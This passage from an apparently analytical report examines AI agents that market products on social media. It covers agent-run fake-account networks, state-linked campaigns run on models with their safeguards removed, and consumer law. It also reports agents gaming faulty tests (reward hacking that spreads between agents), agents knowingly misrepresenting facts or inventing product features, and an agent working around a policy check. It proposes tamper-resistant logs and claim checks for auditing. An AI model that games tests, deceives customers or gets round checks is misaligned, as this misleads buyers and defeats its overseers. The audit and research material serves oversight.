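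A company that sells a real product through invented customers fits neither chapter well, because it neither steals gift cards nor supports a candidate. But it seems to meet the current definition if it also tries to avoid detection. Meta also prohibits very frequent posting and buying and selling likes or follows, as Wilkins notes in *AI “Phone Farm” Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*, and these rules may apply too. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted both a spam operation by a commercial marketing company and covert campaigns that probably came from Russia and Iran, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

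### A simulated campaign with ten agents

AI agents may be able to run a network of accounts with very little of the organizing that people need, according to a simulation led by researchers at the University of Southern California. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small social network modeled on X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

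Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the forty shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. At each of 50 steps, agents received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts they followed and half from others. They could post, comment, reshare or follow.

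The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each. In one, they told the ten agents only their goal. In another, they also told the agents who their teammates were. In the most organized version, the agents also had a private channel where, every five steps, they reviewed how their recent posts had performed and each made three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into a ranked list of five strategies for the whole team.

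| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Joint planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of possible links between teammates that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents reshared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
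| Ordinary users' reshares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Agents that knew who their teammates were became about as tightly connected as agents that planned together. An agent that recognizes a teammate's post has a reason to reshare it, and the added engagement gives the next teammate another reason. One agent explained that it wanted to reshare a post because the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". The team settled on the same successful posts without discussing them. The agents that planned together mostly recommended tactics the other agents were already using, such as boosting popular posts, promoting each other and repeating a shared message.

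Planning made more difference outside the team than within it. Knowing teammates produced about 60% of the total gain in reshares by ordinary users and about 40% of the gain in hashtag use. These fractions are rough because each version was run only three times, but "nearly as effective" seems to describe the team's internal behavior better than its reach. In all versions, ordinary users left about one comment for every three campaign posts, and the audience did not become more varied.

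The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agents were told to coordinate. According to the main text, they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to an appendix, the prompt that named their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents cooperated partly because the researchers told them to. The team's small size also limited what planning could add, since 89% of possible links between teammates already existed without it.

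The agents that knew only their goal are the most interesting for marketing. 82% of their reshares went to teammates, though teammates were only nine of the 49 other accounts. Their posts were also nearly as similar to one another as those of the agents that planned together. Sharing a model, goal and hashtag was apparently enough to make them look like a team.

Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents. But the audience consisted of language models too, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether people would have spread the hashtag.

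### Doublespeed's invented customers

The San Francisco startup Doublespeed sells a network of AI-generated accounts to advertisers. *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (Maiberg, 2025) reported prices of $1,500 to $7,500 a month. The most expensive plan allowed 3,000 posts a month, or $2.50 a post. The company's website said that its best-performing content became training data for later posts and that "winners get cloned". This could have meant fine-tuning a model on successful posts or just giving it those posts to imitate.

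The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested $1 million in Doublespeed. The firm's page on Doublespeed advertises "autonomous creators" that learn from every interaction and drive conversions. But a person did the last 5% of the work on each post, according to Maiberg, and the accounts still needed human involvement in July 2026, according to 商傳媒's *矽谷新創擁抱虛無主義 AI農場成社群行銷新常態* (2026).

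Running many accounts also helps an agent learn faster which ads work. An agent that posts three times a day from one account needs about a month to try 100 versions of an ad, but with 100 accounts it can try them in an afternoon.

In late 2025 an anonymous hacker got into the system Doublespeed used to control its accounts. The hacker reported the security hole to the company on October 31 but still had access when 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* appeared in December. The hacker could control about 1,100 smartphones and provided a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 of them were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads, according to IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans*.

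One account, named Chloe Davis, had published nearly 200 slideshows of an AI-generated middle-aged woman. She usually talked about her aches and how she dealt with them, and the last picture always showed someone using a Vibit massage roller. Another account showed a young woman who claimed to study at the University of California, Los Angeles. She called the supplement industry a fraud while recommending Rosabella's moringa. Her criticism made the recommendation more believable because viewers would not expect a critic of the industry to advertise a supplement.

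Rosabella did not respond to reporters about the breach, according to IBTimes UK. The reports on the breach don't establish who paid for the posts, and an affiliate may have hired Doublespeed without Rosabella's knowledge.

TikTok labeled the accounts after reporters told it about the network. Viewers can learn from a label that Chloe Davis is not a real person, but not that the same company runs hundreds of other accounts.

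The breach also showed that anyone who takes over the company's central system can post from every account at once. A hacker later compromised Doublespeed again and tried to make its accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes*. A thief could have used the same access to send followers to a fake shop.

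The service's effect on sales is unclear. Cofounder Zuhair Lakhani said 15 accounts got 4.7 million views for one client in less than four weeks, but gave no sales figures. In 2026 the company claimed about 6,000 businesses were on its waitlist. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* remarked that attention seemed to be the only thing the company had successfully produced.

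### State-linked groups and a company's "experiment"

Doublespeed says that it doesn't support political campaigns, but others have used agents for them. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), an article in The New York Times, reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to US officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated the messages. They ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and the operators had usually turned off the safeguards against such use. A reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes the campaigns as crude.

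The officials and researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as Americans in major cities and spread memes critical of the Republican Party.

Meta described what appears to be the same Iranian network less dramatically. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts and said the operators had used AI to make some of the content. Meta called the campaign's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". In the same month, it wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. The Times's sources may have known things that Meta didn't publish. Both descriptions could also be accurate if the agents did most of the work in a small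 campaign.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and put agents in control of them, though only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Its cofounder Maor Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents published posts for and against Israel's prime minister before an election. That is consistent with a test, but an operator who wanted engagement from either side could do the same. Sellek admitted that the company should have told the platforms, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Meta said it had removed most of the accounts. The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts were also part of an undisclosed experiment, though a smaller one.

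DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can make such campaigns larger and better, but that it is still unclear whether they change anyone's opinion. A seller can see within days which account brought in orders, while a government can count followers but can't easily find out whether it has changed people's minds. A commercial network could therefore improve faster than a political one, even with the same models.

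### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other without anyone directing them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first experiments, agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could honestly submit working code and accept the failed test, or point out the fault. They could also cheat by tailoring their code to pass the faulty test, which broke the instructions.

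When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid found that the increase came from telling the teams, in one sentence, that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone got the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

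Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Competitors' posts are public and often show their like counts, so posting agents have something similar to Vaid's shared file. The sales target corresponds to the sentence about accepted code. If one seller's agent writes "only three left" when the warehouse is full and the post does well, other agents may copy it. If removing the post helps as little as rejection did in Vaid's experiments, agents that have already seen it might still copy it.

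The comparison is limited because Vaid's agents were on the same team and worked on the same kind of problem, and a cheat in code is easy to reuse. A false claim about a mug may not help an agent selling shoes, and likes are a less certain sign of success than an "accepted" label. But agents do not have to be on the same team to copy each other. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, seller agents copied the rivals that buyers chose most often.

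### When similar posts are not coordination

A platform that finds 50 accounts with nearly identical posts has to work out whether one operator runs them. The table applies the definition at the start of this section to some simple cases.

| Case | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour? |
| --- | --- |
| One agent runs one account with an invented persona | No, though it deceives people about its identity |
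| A brand's agents run ten accounts for ten countries, all under the brand's name | No, because everyone can see who runs them |
| A brand's agents run ten accounts that pose as independent customers | Yes, even if the agents never communicate |
| Ten companies' agents copy the same successful post, each under its company's name | No, because the companies have not agreed on anything and do not hide who they are |

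The ten independent companies' agents could look very much like a network. If they use the same model, they will tend to choose similar phrases. They will also find the same successful posts to imitate, and may learn to post at the same hours, when customers are online. The simulation by Orlando and colleagues shows how similar agents can become without knowing about each other. It probably overstates the effect for separate companies, because its agents all promoted one candidate with one hashtag, while real companies sell different products and write their own instructions.

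Ten accounts that promise "hot all day" can do the same harm whether they belong to one operator or to ten independent companies. In both cases, the reader may make the same mistake as with the massage roller and treat ten copies of one idea as ten independent pieces of evidence. But the remedy is different. A platform can shut down a network by removing its operator, whereas independent companies have no common operator, so each has to correct its own claim. Banning them together would also punish any company whose mug does stay hot all day.

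A harder case is a marketing vendor whose system runs accounts for ten clients and uses each client's results to write posts for the others. The accounts are technically under common control, but there is no deception if each one names the company it represents. It would be deceptive for the vendor to have the accounts praise each other's products while appearing independent, and the vendor could do this without any of the clients knowing.

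Agents with different owners might also start helping each other. An agent could discover that when it reshares a certain account's posts, that account reshares the agent's posts in return. The two agents would then make each other look more popular than they are, even though neither owner agreed to it. It seems fair to call this an accident at first, and coordination once the owners know and let it continue. Using real identities would not necessarily protect them. In 2021, Facebook extended its approach for troll farms to groups of real accounts that break its rules together, as Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*.

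### What platforms can look for

Platforms mainly look at how accounts behave together, because convincing text no longer shows that a person wrote it. According to Ballon, the USC researchers recommend checking whether accounts share the same content, quickly reinforce one another, or push nearly identical messages despite having no obvious connection. Meta combines behavioral signals with technical indicators and says it enforces its rules on coordination regardless of the posts' content.

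Similar wording alone is weak evidence of coordination, since independent agents may copy the same source. Accounts promoting each other's posts is stronger evidence, because competing mug companies, for example, have good reasons to imitate each other's advertising but little reason to promote each other. Records of who owns and pays for the accounts are stronger still, though outside researchers rarely have access to them.

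Platforms may also hesitate to act on what they find. Luca Luceri, one of the USC researchers, pointed out that aggressive bot detection could reduce the number of active users, which companies that depend on attention may not want. A network of fake customers that posts, comments and reshares also raises the engagement figures that platforms report as growth.

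## Rules that already apply to deceptive and automated marketing

Consumer law prohibits fake customers even where a platform tolerates them. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, charged TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC's complaint, TruHeight had no adequate scientific evidence for that promise, and its employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews in the names of customers. The FTC also alleged that the company used bots posing as real people to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, reports that the FTC accused TruHeight of buying more than 150 fake profiles.

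The company and its two owners settled. The FTC's final order sets a $4 million judgment but suspends the rest once they pay $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. The FTC stopped this campaign without a law about AI, and a posting agent could easily run a similar one.

### Four posts about a travel mug

Suppose the agent that sells the travel mug publishes these posts:

- "The lid never leaks," although the lid leaks.
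- "Maria, a nurse, takes hers on every night shift," although Maria does not exist.
- A recommendation from an account that looks like a coffee lover's diary, with no hint that the seller runs it.
- "40% off until midnight," although the price will be the same tomorrow.

| Post | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented feature | Deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act | Misleading action | Misleading action |
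| Invented customer | Section 5, plus the 2024 rule on reviews | On the blacklist, as a false endorsement | On the list of banned practices |
| Undisclosed advertisement | Section 5, as the Endorsement Guides explain | On the blacklist, as posing as a consumer | On the list of banned practices |
| False countdown | Deceptive under Section 5 | On the blacklist, as a false time limit | On the list of banned practices |

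Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The leaking lid is a simple example. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first false claim of this kind. It can obtain an order, after which each breach can bring a fine of up to $53,088. The invented nurse is riskier for the seller because the Reviews and Testimonials Rule, in effect since October 21, 2024, allows fines of that size without an earlier order. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) notes that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. The maximum fine did not rise with inflation this year because a lapse in government funding left no price data for October 2025, according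 to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the rule's other bans. A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, pass off its own review site as independent, or suppress bad reviews while claiming to show every review. It also may not misuse fake followers, likes or views. An agent that could spend money might discover any of these tactics by testing, but an agent that can only post is most likely to make up a customer.

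The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover the coffee diary. The agency last updated them in July 2023, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Warns 10 Companies*. Anyone who recommends a product must disclose a connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect, such as payment. The Guides also cover an endorser who only appears to be a person, so they apply even though the diarist is invented. But they explain how the FTC applies Section 5, and violating them doesn't in itself carry a fine. Violating the Reviews Rule does, but its disclosure requirement applies only to insiders such as managers and employees. An account under the seller's own name usually needs no further disclosure, because readers can see who is selling.

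A false countdown misleads people about the price they will pay if they wait. A US class action from June 2026 accuses the lender Earnest of falsely advertising lower rates as available for a limited time. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Takes TruHeight’s Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs* lists the case as pending.

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The directive blacklists some practices, such as false countdowns, as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they changed anyone's decision. In the case of the leaking lid, the authority has to show that the claim was likely to affect what an average consumer would do.

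The United Kingdom has similar lists in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now rule that a company broke them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act also bans offering traders services that help them post fake reviews, which affects companies that sell such tools.

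### When a post has to admit that an AI made it

The law treats labeling a post as an advertisement separately from labeling it as AI-generated, and several newer rules concern only AI.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has the duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's bot disclosure law | A bot that hides what it is to deceive people into buying or voting | Whoever uses the bot | July 2019 |
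| New York's synthetic performer law | An AI-generated human performer in an advertisement | The business that makes the advertisement | June 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system that interacts directly with people | The system's provider | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI-generated text, images, audio or video | The system's provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for older systems |
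| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | Whoever uses the system | August 2, 2026 |

New York's law covers the AI-generated doctors and weeping shopkeepers on TikTok. The advertisement needs a label even if nothing in it is misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The law applies to any company whose advertisements reach New Yorkers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026), and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A Chinese agency quoted the Times $10 a video, so a first penalty equals the price of 100 videos.

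McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let individuals sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the state. In *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, Hilfer (2026) warned in January that a presidential executive order made it unclear whether federal law would override the state law.

The EU amended its AI Act this summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27. The main change was a delay for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Marketing agents generally aren't in that category. The transparency duties in Article 50 started on August 2 as planned, except that systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the requirement to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, as Lewis Silkin's *Council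 of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That requirement now applies to all of them.

A machine-readable mark helps software recognise AI content, but someone scrolling through a feed won't see it. Whether Article 50 also requires a visible disclosure depends on what the agent publishes. If it answers questions under its posts, it is interacting with people, and the provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. If it uses a deepfake of a real athlete, the owner must say so. The definition of a deepfake refers to content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it is less clear whether an entirely invented customer counts.

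The visible label requirement for text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A product claim such as "Hot for four hours" is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. So a text post from a brand's own account usually needs no visible statement that an AI wrote it, in the EU or in the United States.

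Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the article's duties and that a voluntary code covers the marking of AI content.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

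Most marketing does not meet this standard. A false countdown may get someone to buy a mug today, but losing $20 is not significant harm. The advertisement that ranked a herbal supplement above kidney medication is much more likely to meet it, because believing the advertisement could seriously damage a patient's health. Under the AI Act's recitals, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

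The 2026 amendments added prohibitions, including one on systems designed to generate sexual images of people without their consent, but these have little to do with marketing ordinary products.

### The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the existing bans and add nearly twenty obligations for the digital market. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the final law takes effect.

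Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, influencers would have to label each promotional post with the word "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that brands would have to make sure their influencers comply. That would make it harder for a supplement company to blame its affiliates. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to a persona like Chloe Davis, the invented user of massage rollers. The proposal defines influencers as traders who use their popularity to promote products for payment, and an invented person is not paid. A regulator could treat the company behind the account as the influencer, or rely on the existing ban on posing as a consumer.

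The proposal also changes who counts as a vulnerable consumer. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, while the new text would include people whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune or circumstance. This could help someone with a serious illness whom an agent reaches by promising an end to pain. The rule on personalised advertising would ban profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data, but the agent in the joint pain example had no health data and found its audience through sales figures alone. The Commission considered a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but left it out.

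DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the new act would duplicate existing law, which already covers false urgency, misleading advertising and influencer marketing. That is largely true of the four mug posts. The better argument for the proposal is enforcement, because the Commission could investigate some EU-wide violations itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the text but list AI agents among the subjects that still need careful study.

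### Who answers for a post that nobody wrote

An AI agent can't own money or appear in court, so responsibility falls on people and companies. It falls first on the business that sells the product, which profits from the post, chose to use the agent and is responsible for its own advertising no matter who or what wrote it. The owners may be liable too. The caption of the FTC's TruHeight complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, lists both owners individually as well as the company.

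A marketing agency that runs the agent for a client may also be liable. Under the Endorsement Guides, its liability depends on whether it knew or should have known that an endorsement was deceptive. Under the EU directive, anyone acting on a trader's behalf also counts as a trader. A company like Doublespeed looks more like an agency than a software supplier, because it creates the personas and publishes their recommendations. The Reviews Rule also expressly covers creating and selling fake testimonials.

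Regulators have a weaker case against a company that only sells the tool, at least in the United States. The FTC brought such a case against Rytr, an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr did not post any reviews itself. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes the FTC's argument, which was partly that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

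A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and found that the original complaint had not shown a violation. The FTC now holds that the mere possibility of misuse does not make a tool illegal. That position is reasonable for a general writing assistant but less convincing for a feature that writes detailed reviews for people who supply almost no facts about their experience. The UK bans helping traders post fake reviews, so it could treat such a feature differently.

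Tool sellers still have to be honest with their own customers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The orders settle charges that the firms deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

The developer of the underlying model is the party least directly involved in the post, and none of these American cases names such a developer. If the FTC won't hold Rytr responsible for a feature designed to write reviews, it is unlikely to hold OpenAI or Anthropic responsible for a general model that a mug shop uses. In the EU, the developer may have to build machine-readable marks into the model's output, but that duty doesn't make it liable for a false claim about a mug's lid.

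### Whether intent matters

Nobody asked the agent in these examples to lie, and under the general consumer laws that is no defence.

| Rule | What the business must have known or intended |
| --- | --- |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Nothing |
| Fines under the Reviews Rule | It knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew |
| California's bot disclosure law | It intended to mislead people about the bot |
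| New York's synthetic performer law | It actually knew of the AI performer |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | It need not have intended harm |

In an earlier blog post on AI and persuasion, FTC staff said they were concerned about companies steering people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not". Whether a company knew matters more when courts set the penalty. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains that courts weigh a company's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay. Each day of a knowing violation can also count as a separate violation. A seller whose own product record lists four hours of heat will struggle to argue that it didn't know "hot all day" was false.

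The rules written specifically for bots and synthetic people depend most on what the owner knew or intended, so they are a poor fit for an agent that changes by itself. If an agent drops its AI disclosure because posts sell better without it, California's law may not apply, because the owner never intended to mislead anyone. Recording Law's *New York's Synthetic Performer AI Ad Law Takes Effect* (2026) describes New York's requirement of actual knowledge. That requirement could also protect an owner who never looks at the videos, but not one who chose the avatar.

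The EU's ban on manipulation covers subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques that distort behaviour, even if distortion is not the objective. It is unclear whether an agent that found a technique by testing drafts used it purposefully.

### Few cases so far

FTC staff took the first enforcement step under the Reviews Rule in December 2025, when they sent warning letters to ten companies. The letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and contained no finding that anyone had broken the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025). Enforcement against TruHeight followed in April 2026. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over claims that do not depend on the use of AI. They allege that the company advertised fictitious local repair businesses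 and posted five-star reviews for them.

In November 2026 the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to return $100 million to consumers over several allegations, including that it suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. In September the FTC also asked for comments on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams spread, according to another Newsroom America item.

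The fines look large compared with what a single post earns, but regulators penalise very few posts. If an invented customer story brings in $50 of profit and the penalty is always the full $53,088, posting such stories is still profitable on average when regulators penalise fewer than about one in 1,060. An agent can write a thousand of them in an afternoon. In practice, the penalty per violation can be far below the maximum. TruHeight's $750,000 equals the maximum penalty for only about 14 violations, and its website alone had several thousand fake reviews. However, much of that conduct took place before the rule applied, and the company couldn't pay more.

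Private parties can also challenge deceptive marketing. Competitors have brought complaints over reviews to the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, and consumers have filed class actions under state laws. Humann took another private route by suing the maker of Rosabella. These cases may reach conduct that the FTC has no time to pursue, but someone first has to notice the post and be willing to pay a lawyer.

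### What an agent can still post lawfully

The slogan "The mug that will change your mornings" breaks none of these rules. American law tolerates this kind of vague exaggeration, called puffery, because reasonable buyers don't take it as a statement of fact. The EU directive expressly allows exaggerated statements that people aren't meant to take literally. The exception makes sense for slogans, but if a seller blocks only checkable false claims, an agent has an incentive to shift to claims that nobody can check. Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbots, for example, steered people effectively while inventing few facts. The post that calls people who use paper cups lazy and selfish is probably lawful too.

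Ordinary posts also get less scrutiny than paid advertisements, even though the same bans on deception apply to both. Platforms review paid advertisements, and EU law requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of those ads. A free post on a brand's own account doesn't go through that review or enter the archive. If the agent deletes the post the next day, a regulator may not be able to find a public copy.

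## Auditing from inside: logs, claim checks and controlled comparisons

A regulator may never see a post that the agent deleted after a day, but the company that runs the agent can keep everything the agent wrote. With those records, the company or an outside auditor with full access can test whether the agent became less honest as it got better at selling.

There seems to be no published standard for auditing an agent that posts in public. The logging advice below comes from recent work on AI agents in general. The rest of the procedure is a proposal that applies ordinary statistics, and methods from studies of simulated sellers, to a public account. The procedure has not been tested as a whole.

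### What to record

Sales figures show what an agent achieved but not how. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that benchmark scores can hide costly mistakes, such as refunding a customer twice the correct amount. They recommend recording an agent's inputs, the steps it took and its outputs. For a posting agent, the log would contain roughly the following.

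| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| The goal, the commercial metric and the period it covers | What the owner rewarded |
| Every prompt, with the sales data and memory notes the model read | Whether an instruction or a past success led to a claim |
| The model's version | Whether behavior changed because the model did |
| All drafts and their test results | Whether testing favors false claims |
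| Blocked posts, retries and approvals | Whether the agent reworded a claim to get it past a filter |
| The product record as it stood that day | What the seller knew when the post appeared |
| Showings, orders, refunds, complaints and deletions | How many people each post reached, and what happened next |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the plans an agent rejected, which for a posting agent are mostly unpublished drafts. Comparing all drafts with published posts can help show where false claims come from. Suppose that 1% of an agent's drafts contain a false claim but 6% of its published posts do. The model rarely makes false claims, but the testing process favors the drafts that contain them. If the rate is 6% in both, the cause is the model or its instructions, and testing fewer drafts won't help.

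Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt. An auditor can't tell from a log of the final email alone whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the check. They also prove that if the log lacks a field that a rule depends on, no number of other entries can establish whether the agent followed the rule. A company that requires human approval for health claims therefore has to record who approved each post.

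Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log should include that too. Li and colleagues found 69 emails from the vending agents that passed their checks of the text, although the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. But they also had the reasoning for 131 emails with false factual claims, and none of it confirmed an intent to deceive. They could read only summaries of the reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of honesty.

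The agent must not be able to edit its own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. A company could still recompute its whole chain, so an outside auditor should receive the latest code regularly. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and recording it securely added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

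Logs of replies to customers may contain details about the customers' health. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that such records support redaction and limits on how long a company keeps them. A seller has to keep the logs for longer than the refund period so that they are still available when customers complain.

### Checking each claim

In a claim check, a language model lists the factual claims in a post, and then software or a person compares each one with the product record. Li and colleagues checked their emails in much this way and repeated the analysis with two other models. When the models disagreed about which emails to flag, 72% of the disagreements arose because one model had missed a checkable claim. Where both had found comparable claims, the software almost always gave the same result. It therefore makes sense to have two different models list the claims and to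 check every claim that either one finds.

Facts that change during the day need special care. Li and colleagues' check flagged too many honest statements about an agent's current cash balance, so they stopped counting such statements as false. A post that says "only three left" raises the same problem, so the stock figure needs a time as well as a date.

Each claim should be marked "supported", "contradicted" or "not in the record". An audit that looked only for contradictions would miss claims that the record doesn't cover, which can be the larger problem. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a small shopping assistant before and after training it to satisfy users. When the product data didn't include a feature the user wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the product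 lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

This check is still needed when the agent has access to the product record. The vending agents could use a banking tool to verify any claim about a payment, yet they made 137 false ones. In 73% of those cases, the agent had looked at its account within the previous simulated day.

### When most of the flagged posts are honest

Suppose an agent has written 10,000 posts and 1% of them contain a false claim. The checker catches 80% of these posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

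| | False posts | Honest posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

More than half of the 179 flagged posts are honest. Even a checker that caught every false post would flag about as many honest posts as false ones, because honest posts are 99 times as common.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors looking for rare, serious incidents to focus on missing none, since a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. Reading 179 posts at two minutes each takes about six hours. But a company that used the share of flagged posts as its rate of false claims would report 1.8% when the true rate was 1%.

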